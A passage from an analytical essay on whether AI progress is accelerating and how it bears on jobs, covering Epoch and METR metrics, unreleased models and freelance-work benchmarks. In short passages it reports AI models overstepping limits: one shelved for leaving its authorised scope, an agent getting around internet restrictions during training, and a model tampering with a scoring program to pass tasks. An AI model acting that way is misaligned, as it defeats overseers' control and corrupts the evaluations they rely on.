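Acemoglu's recent statements reflect both sides of the theory. Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon* reports his guess that AI will affect only about 5 percent of jobs in ten years. But NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu* reports a CBS interview of October 2026 in which he warned that unemployment could triple in the next decade in the worst case, if governments and businesses do nothing. His modest forecast is compatible with that worst case, but his July essay, which expects slow effects, is harder to reconcile with his remark to CBS that the transformation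 is taking one or two years. He consistently rejects Andreessen's confidence that new jobs will appear by themselves. He told CBS that jobs like those of the more than 100,000 freelancers in the company Mercor's network, who help to train AI, are few compared with those AI will replace.

The job-creation argument is weakest if AI can do nearly everything. In the table above, translators gain hours when demand is elastic because each document still needs some of their time. If AI does the whole job, customers may order ten times as many documents without adding an hour of human work. Huang could be right that the world won't run out of ideas, but companies might use AI to carry them out. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of what role is left for human brain power once machines take over thinking as well as physical work.

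Andreessen considers the extreme case in which machines replace all existing human labour. He writes that prices would fall to almost nothing and entrepreneurs would hire people and AI as fast as they could to meet the new demand, but he does not explain why they would still need people. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Tawil quotes, thinks labour may become "optional for the economy" if researchers achieve artificial general intelligence.

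Some demand for human workers would survive even then, because people may want a human therapist, waiter or judge whatever a machine can do, and the law may require one. But there may not be enough of these jobs for everyone, and other workers' jobs are secure only while AI can't do the work without them. Optimism about employment therefore depends on Marcus and LeCun being at least partly right.

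## Whether frequent releases mean faster progress

In his February post, Shumer claimed that new models were coming out at shorter intervals and that each beat the last by a wider margin. Epoch AI publishes a release date and an Epoch Capabilities Index score for each model it has rated, which makes it possible to check both claims. Eighteen models had the highest score of any model when they came out, from GPT-4 in March 2023, with 126 points, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, with 162.

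| Model | Developer | Released | Days since last record | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 352 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 40 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 34 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 38 | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 84 | 6.6 |
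| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 31 March 2025 | 104 | 2.0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 16 | 2.4 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 55 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 58 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 61 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 42 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 23 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 1.2 |
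| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 3.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 47 | 0.8 |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch's finding that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months, the second-longest lead after GPT-4's.

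The best model changes far more often than it did in 2023, but nearly all of that increase came in early 2024. Models broke the record every five or six weeks that spring, and every four to eight weeks in the first half of 2026. The gains from each new record have not grown either. The two largest came in September and December 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. No record since then has added more than 3.2 points.

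The count of 17 also overstates how competitive the contest was. In eight cases OpenAI overtook its own previous model. Four of the gains were smaller than one point, well within the margin of error. GPT-4's true score could plausibly be from 121 to 130, so Claude 3 Opus's 0.3-point lead doesn't establish that it was better.

### Releases per year and points per release

The speed of progress is the number of record-setting releases in a year multiplied by the average gain from each. Suppose the record score rises by 15 points a year, roughly the pace that Epoch AI has measured since April 2024. Two releases of 7.5 points would produce that rise, and so would six releases of 2.5 points. With six releases, a new best model would appear every two months instead of every six, but the record score at the end of the year would be the same.

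In Epoch's index, the record score rose about twice as much in part of 2026 as in the same part of 2024, though it was broken the same number of times. Epoch rated 38 models released between 1 January and 13 August 2024, and four of them set records, raising the top score by 3.8 points in total. It rated 58 models released between the same dates in 2026, and again four set records, but they raised the top score by 7.4 points. Epoch chooses which models to rate, so these are not complete counts of releases, and totals over such short periods depend heavily on which models happen to fall inside them.

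Progress can even speed up while records become rarer. Between the end of February and 20 June 2024, three new records added 3.5 points in sixteen weeks, a pace of about 11 points a year. The next two took almost six months but added 12.7 points, or about 26 a year.

In the summer of 2026, ten developers released twenty models that Epoch rated in the two months after Fable 5 came out, but none scored higher than Fable 5. Claude Opus 5, also from Anthropic, came closest, within a point. Fable 5 had led for twelve weeks when Epoch took its data on 1 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a few days later, too late for the table.

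### What shortens the interval between releases

Competition alone can make new records more frequent without making progress faster. Suppose four equally good companies each release one model a year, and each model scores 12 points higher than the company's last. If all four release in January, the record rises once a year, by 12 points. If they spread their release dates evenly, it rises every three months, by 3 points, even though no company is improving any faster.

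More companies now release models that are only slightly behind the best ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier in that time came from the United States. Companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have therefore released many models without advancing the frontier.

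A company can also release a new model without building one from scratch. It first trains a base model on an enormous amount of text, which is slow and expensive, and then trains it further on chosen kinds of task. It can repeat the second stage on the same base model and sell the result each time. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, then trained V3's base model further to make R1, which it released 25 days later. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3. That was a real and cheap gain in capability, but it would be a mistake to estimate a year's progress by assuming a gain of that size every 25 days.

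Within Anthropic's Opus line, the size of each gain has had little to do with the time since the previous release. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5 and scored 5 points higher. The next two versions followed after 70 and 42 days and together gained less than 3 points. Opus 5 came out 57 days later and gained almost 4.

Other releases fill out a range of sizes and prices. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, and all three scored lower than GPT-5.5 Pro, released eleven weeks earlier. Later that month Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 0.3 points lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Such models can still matter for jobs. Luna, the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored the same as GPT-5.3 Codex, which had set the record in February. If that performance is much cheaper to buy in July, an employer may care more about the lower price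 than about the new record.

Finally, companies may launch the same model more than once. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, partners in its Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix software bugs before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Someone counting announcements could easily count such a model twice.

### Models that the public has not seen

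Public releases can also make progress look slower than it is, because companies keep some models to themselves. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models from the assessment, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. METR also identified a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

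Hidden models make the public record understate the pace of progress only while the delay between training and release is growing. If a company always releases its models five months after training them, the public record is five months out of date but rises just as fast. Suppose instead that a company improves its models by 15 points a year, and over that year its delay grows from two months to five. The public then sees nine months' worth of progress, or about 11 points. If the delay shrinks from five months to two, the public sees fifteen months' worth, or about 19 points, and progress looks faster than it is.

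Three training dates are too few to establish which of these is happening at Anthropic, but the scores of the unreleased models are more useful. In the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure is 1.9 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic has not released. The difference is small relative to METR's margin of error, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

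The unreleased models matter more for deciding whether there is a trend. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, Benjamin Todd explained in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* why one unusually strong model might not be the start of a trend. It might be a fluke, Anthropic might have been behind its rivals and caught up, or the company might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large.

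In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that public models alone might show a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before. He thinks the internal models rule this out because they continue the faster pace of improvement.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models and relied on benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a statement that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*,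 2026).

Safety problems kept other models from the public in 2026. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a model reduces the number of public releases but does not make the company's best model less capable.

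A pause in training, by contrast, delays the next model itself. In August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a few months without a release mean that research has slowed or that a company is withholding a better model.

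For employment, the date a model is released to the public matters more than the date it was trained, because an insurer can't replace its claims clerks with a model it can't buy. Even if the insurer could buy it, a model that takes unauthorized actions in tests would be a poor replacement.

### What short cycles change

Frequent releases do bring improvements to users sooner. In the earlier example, a company's research advances steadily by 15 points a year. If the company releases a model once a year, its customers are on average six months, or 7.5 points, behind its research. If it releases one every two months, they are on average one month, or 1.25 points, behind. Switching to the faster schedule gives customers a one-time gain of about 6 points, after which the models they use still improve by 15 points a year.

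Job losses that depend on AI reaching a certain level could therefore begin about five months earlier under the shorter cycle. They might also be less abrupt, since employers and workers would get more warning from six small improvements than from one large one. An employer that reviews its software once a year would notice little difference.

A new model can speed up an AI company's research as soon as its researchers can use it, which may be long before customers can. Anthropic's staff already work with its unreleased models, so the three it finished between July and October could have given them better tools every month or two. Any gain can compound sooner if researchers start using each model earlier to help build the next.

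Holding back a public release does not slow that cycle unless the company also stops using the model internally. OpenAI partly did this in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would pause training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved operating other software, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

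## Whether measured capability is growing faster

Measured capability has grown faster since 2024 than before, but tests of public models do not clearly show a further speed-up in 2026. The evidence comes mainly from METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Growth in time horizons is accelerating only if their doubling time gets shorter, while growth in Epoch's index is accelerating if it gains more points per year than before.

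### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, since four is the square root of 2 × 8. METR leaves out the times of people who give up or get it wrong, so a task may be harder than its length suggests.

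Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, against the logarithm of task length:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)**

Here *t* is the length of the task and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR then plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

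A flat curve of success rate against task length means a model with a long 50% horizon can still fail often on short tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. If the model had a constant chance of failing per minute, as Ord described, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. If the fitted curve held at higher success rates, its 95% horizon would be about two minutes.

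In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar and asks for results at 95% or 99%. But a low bar does not by itself exaggerate the rate of growth. If the slope *b* stays the same from one model to the next, the 50%, 80% and 95% horizons all double together. The 50% horizon grows faster than the others only if the curves get flatter, as seems to have happened with Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon then rose sharply, reaching 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

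### How the doubling time depends on the window

The series looks like this in the round numbers given by Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | late 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
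| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

On these figures, the horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, every three and a half months between o1 and GPT-5, and every three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. The last rate depends heavily on METR's measurement for Opus 4.6, which has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the true figure was 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 was about eight months, and if it was 66 hours, six weeks.

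A line fitted to many models is less sensitive to any one of them, but the answer still depends on where the line starts.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| later readings | about 4 months | 8 times |

The first three rows are METR's own estimates. For the fourth, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

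Every window that starts in 2023 or later gives a shorter doubling time than the full series, which is fairly good evidence that growth sped up. The evidence that the doubling time keeps shrinking is much weaker, because the windows overlap, the shortest ones contain the fewest models, and people chose 2024 as a starting point after seeing the trend change. The later estimates are also longer than 89 days, but they use different data and success rates, so they are not strong evidence of a slowdown either.

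Changes to the test also affect the measured trend. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one, or about tenfold and seventeenfold growth per year. METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. In March it corrected its calculations, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the 89-day rate, which is small compared with the confidence interval for Opus 4.6.

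The series also has gaps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the organisation has limited capacity and may skip some releases.

### Why the newest models are hard to place

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that length unreliable with the suite it was using. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours might produce nearly the same results as one with a horizon of 60 hours, so the 50% series could not reliably show whether growth sped up in the spring of 2026.

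Marcus rightly points out that the task suite still has plenty of room to measure differences between models at an 80% success rate, and even more at 95%. An 80% horizon of 4 hours is well within the suite's range of task lengths, so it is a better basis than the 50% horizon for judging the 2026 trend.

METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated attempts in which it cheated, and METR did not consider its June figures robust. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, completing 45 properly and passing another 20 by tampering with the scoring program. Its success rate is 45 percent if METR counts the cheating as failure, 65 percent if it counts it as success, and 56 percent if it discards those attempts. On a curve as flat as that of Opus 4.5, these rates imply 50%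 horizons of about 6, 23 and 12 hours. The highest is about two doublings above the lowest, which is eight months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

None of the three choices is clearly right. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as failure ignores the chance that the model could have done the work without cheating, although for an employer who wants the task done, cheating is still a failure.

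### METR's update of November 2026

In November, METR published results from a harder set of tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The new tests include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

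METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, which counts against the view that progress had stalled by late 2026. The finding does not show that growth accelerated further, because growth with a constant doubling time is also exponential.

The models did much worse where the work called for judgement. In one test, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the failures on open-ended tasks.

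A score of zero is weak evidence about the rate of progress, because a model far from designing a useful evaluation and a model just short of it would both score zero. The quick gains on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games showed that a real failure can be temporary. If METR repeats the test and later models design useful evaluations, that would be evidence that judgement is improving as well.

METR had seen a similar weakness in its first set of tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messier half, which was most like real work. But METR's original paper found that models were improving at similar rates on both halves, which suggests that messiness lowers performance more than it slows improvement. The models tested date from early 2025 or before.

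Longer and more open-ended tasks are also harder to measure. In METR's original tests, people ran out of time after eight hours. To time a month-long task this way, METR would have to pay several experts for a month each, and some of them would fail. It can estimate the length instead, but any error in the estimate affects the measured horizon. If METR rates a set of tasks at 40 hours and they would really take 20, a model that solves half of them gets a horizon twice as long as its true one.

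Scoring is another difficulty. A program can check in seconds whether code passes its tests, but a researcher has to read a proposed evaluation to judge whether it is good, and another researcher may disagree. The tasks easiest to score are also the easiest to train on. Companies use reinforcement learning to improve models at coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. A test made up of checkable tasks therefore tends to measure the abilities that are improving fastest.

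### How Epoch AI builds its index

Epoch AI's index depends less than METR's time horizon on any one set of tasks. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a number *a* that sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from a table of test results with many gaps. It can compare two models that never took the same test if a third model shares a test with each of them. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

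This is the same kind of curve that METR uses, but a benchmark's difficulty is based on how models perform on it, not on how long humans take. A five-point rise therefore does not correspond to a particular amount of work. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index go with about one doubling of the 80% time horizon among models METR has tested.

Epoch AI found that the record score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year compared with about 8. By the five-point rule, the faster rate doubles the time horizon every four months and the slower one every seven or eight. These doubling times are very close to METR's for recent years and for its full series. Some agreement is expected, because the rule was derived from models that both organisations measured. Still, Epoch's result shows that the 2024 speed-up is not just an artefact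 of METR's software tasks.

A higher score does not always make a model more useful. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

### Whether public models sped up again in 2026

The apparent rate of progress on the index in 2026 depends on the end date. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 1 September 2026, the record rose by 7.5 points, or about 10 points a year. Two days later, OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI rated at 167. Extending the period to that day raises the rate to about 17 points a year. The first rate suggests a slowdown and the second a slight acceleration, but neither is a good guide to the trend.

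Growth estimates over longer periods are steadier. Using data up to 1 September, Epoch AI estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, about the same as its earlier estimate of 15. With Astra's score included, the record remains roughly on that trend. Marcus cites a graph by Naam on which Mythos Preview is not far off the trend, though the model had exceeded the scale of METR's 50% chart. Results from public models therefore give little support for a second acceleration, but one that began in mid-2026 would be hard to detect after so few months.

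The main evidence for an acceleration is the 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on Anthropic's internal version of the index, but that ratio depends on the years used for comparison. Infobae reports that METR warned growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration.

### How saturation distorts a trend

A benchmark is saturated once the best models get nearly everything right. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers checked it.

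Percentage scores can give a false picture of the rate of progress. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give two examples in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 10 percent to about 25 percent during 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 75 percent in December 2024 to 85 percent in October 2025.

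Suppose capability then kept rising in equal steps and scores followed an S-shaped curve like Epoch AI's. The FrontierMath score would go from 10 percent to 25, 50, 75 and 90, so progress would appear to speed up and then slow down. The GPQA score would go from 75 percent to 85, 91 and 95, so progress would appear to slow down throughout. Someone who followed only one of these benchmarks could draw the wrong conclusion about acceleration. By September 2026 Epoch AI had declared even the hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated.

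An index corrects for the shape of the curve, but it can't recover information that a saturated test no longer provides. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the difference between 98 and 99 percent is two questions, which could come from two lucky guesses or two mistakes in the answer key. The formula gives that difference as much weight as the one between 50 and 67 percent, because both double the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Epoch AI therefore has to keep adding harder benchmarks, just as METR has to keep adding longer tasks. Each addition makes the newest part of the trend depend on tests that older models have barely taken or can't do at all.

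### What the trend implies for the next few years

A skilled person works about 167 hours in a month. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so reaching a month would take about a 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. The middle column of the table gives the waiting time from February 2026. The outer columns start from the two ends of METR's confidence interval.

| Doubling time | From 5 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
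|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 4 months | 20 months | 15 months | 5 months |
| 7 months | 35 months | 27 months | 9 months |

If models start at 12-hour tasks, they would reach month-long tasks between January 2027 and the spring of 2028. Uncertainty about the starting point widens the range at least as much as uncertainty about the doubling time. The 66-hour column now looks too optimistic. Even its slowest case would have reached month-long tasks by November, but Naam reproduces a chart from that month in which Todd estimates that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

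Models will reach a one-month horizon later if they must succeed more reliably. The 80% horizon was 4 hours in early 2026, so a month is 5.4 doublings away, which would take almost two years at four months per doubling. These dates apply only to tasks like those in METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that success on two-to-four-hour research tasks inside the company rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. Naam puts the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks at about 16 minutes.

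All these calculations assume that whatever has driven the trend will continue. One driver has been compute, which has grown exponentially along with time horizons. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a shortage of power, capital or wider economic growth could slow the growth of compute. They add that better algorithms have historically depended on compute too, because researchers need it to find and test them.

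Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker model how such a slowdown might affect time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In their model, time horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and spending on compute also improves algorithms. Both compute and time horizons grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From the model and these trends, they derive that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew at half its past rate, a doubling time of four months would become eight, and the 15-month wait in the table would become 30.

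They then apply the model to OpenAI's projections of its own compute. In one case, an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than it would if the trend simply continued. A delay that long would undermine a forecast of mass job losses within a few years, at least if those losses depended on models that can work alone for a month.

The model's weak point is its assumption that AI can't accelerate progress by improving algorithms without more compute. People who expect runaway progress think it will. If AI can make research much more productive with the same computers, time horizons could keep doubling every few months after growth in compute slows. If it can't, extrapolating from the years of rapid investment will overestimate future time horizons.

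## Whether benchmark gains carry over to paid work

Models have become better at paid work as benchmark scores have risen, but the share of that work they can finish varies greatly from test to test. In one large survey, experienced workers said they would use most of the short written answers that models gave them. On complete freelance projects, the best model still fails more often than it succeeds, although a year ago no model came close to its current success rate.

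### What experienced workers would accept

The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT's FutureTech group. The study started with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. GPT-4 selected the 11,768 tasks on which it estimated that a language model could save a worker at least 10 percent of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic assignments for these tasks, each with all the information needed to do the work. Five models, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each assignment in up to 700 words.

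People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 meant that a manager could use the answer as it stood, but it was only just good enough. An 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. Across all models, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, 49.7 percent scored at least 8 and 27 percent scored 9.

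Those averages include some old and weak models. The best models of mid-2024 gave usable answers on about 60 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 the figure was above 70 percent. If the trend holds, by 2030 the best models will give usable answers on 88 to 97 percent of the survey's tasks, depending on task length, and answers of average-worker quality on 85 to 96 percent. Mertens and colleagues treat these projections as an upper bound because growth in compute and improvements in algorithms may slow.

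The survey probably makes models look more useful to an employer than they are. It leaves out the third of O\*NET tasks that GPT-4 rated as ones AI could do little for. It also gives the model facts that an employee would have to find. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) identifies privacy rules and companies' proprietary systems as the main obstacles to further time savings, apart from the inherent limits of a chatbot. The raters only read the answers, so they could miss a mistake that would come to light later, when somebody relied on the answer.

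In other ways the survey put the models at a disadvantage. They had one attempt, no outside files or software, and a word limit. The newest model was also almost a year old when the July version appeared.

None of these results measure whole jobs. Success rates ranged from 49.8 percent for legal work to 69 percent for installation, maintenance and repair, but the repair figure covers only the written part of the work. As Ethan Mollick notes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

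### How much warning workers would get

The title of the MIT study refers to two ways AI could improve. In a "crashing wave", a model does well on short tasks and badly on long ones, with a steep drop in between. Each new model moves the drop towards longer tasks, so AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", success depends much less on length, and each new model does somewhat better on tasks of every length.

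Mertens and colleagues found that when a task took ten times as long, the success rate fell by only about 7 percentage points. The fitted curve in METR's study of software and research tasks was four times as steep. Errors in the estimated task lengths could flatten the Mertens curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues think it is more likely that the curves differ because METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while the tasks in their survey are more open-ended and varied.

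The table shows what each curve implies for someone whose work AI can do 10 percent of the time today. The steep column uses the slope of Claude Opus 4.5's results in METR's tests and a time horizon that doubles every four months. The flat column uses the MIT slope and the MIT doubling time of 2.7 months.

| Time from now | Success rate, steep curve | Success rate, flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10% | 10% |
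| 1 year | 27% | 14% |
| 2 years | 56% | 19% |
| 3 years | 81% | 25% |
| 4 years | 94% | 32% |

Progress is slower on the flat curve, even though the doubling time is shorter. Tasks twice as long are hardly any harder on that curve, so a small improvement doubles the horizon. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

They conclude that governments still have several years to prepare. But workers can't escape a rising tide by moving to longer or harder kinds of written work, because AI is improving at those too. On a crashing wave, by contrast, someone whose tasks take a week may be safe for some time after AI has mastered hour-long tasks.

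Even so, slow improvement in AI could cause rapid job losses. Suppose employers hand over a task only once AI succeeds at it 90 percent of the time. In the MIT model, the best systems' success rates in mid-2024 ran from 67 percent on tasks of about six minutes to 44 percent on tasks of about five days. At the measured pace, the success rate on the five-day tasks would rise from 44 to 67 percent in less than three years. Nearly all the written tasks in the survey would then pass the employers' threshold within three years of one another. That is fast enough for a labour shock if employers act at once, though workers would have had warning.

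### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can deliver a finished product that a client would pay for. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had sold on the platform Upwork. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects span 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of work, worth more than $140,000. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good.

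In one project, the client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The agent had to deliver a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes Claude Fable 5's ring as much better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone are crude.

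United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports that when the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects and GPT-5 on 1.7 percent. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. In the 10 November ranking, published in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 41.3 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8 percent.

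The best agent's success rate doubled about every three months. A percentage can't keep doubling for long, so it helps to look at the odds instead. In October 2025 the best agent failed 39 times for every success, and thirteen months later the best agent at that point failed 1.4 times. The odds of success therefore improved 27-fold over those thirteen months, compared with about 1.4-fold a year in the MIT survey. Progress on complete projects has looked much more like a wave than the MIT results suggest, at least in its speed.

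Some of the gain came from a better set-up rather than better models. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise its work. The gain is still real, because an employer could do the same.

The latest jump also comes largely from one model, Fable 5.2. Its score is more than twice the 17.9 percent of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and almost twice GPT-6 Astra's. The gap with Astra is smaller on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, where Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 percent and Astra 41.4 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

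The projects involve no conversations with the client and none runs for months, so a score of 41 percent does not mean that AI can do 41 percent of all remote work. Welingelichte Kringen reports that models do best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and finding data. They do worst when many files must be consistent with one another, as in the plans and 3D model of a house, and they often fail at programming projects too.

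The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on projects that take people longer, and if anything slightly more so. Models could not transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. A forecast of when models will manage month-long software tasks is therefore a poor guide to when they will replace an illustrator or a sound engineer.

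### Why tests of the same models disagree

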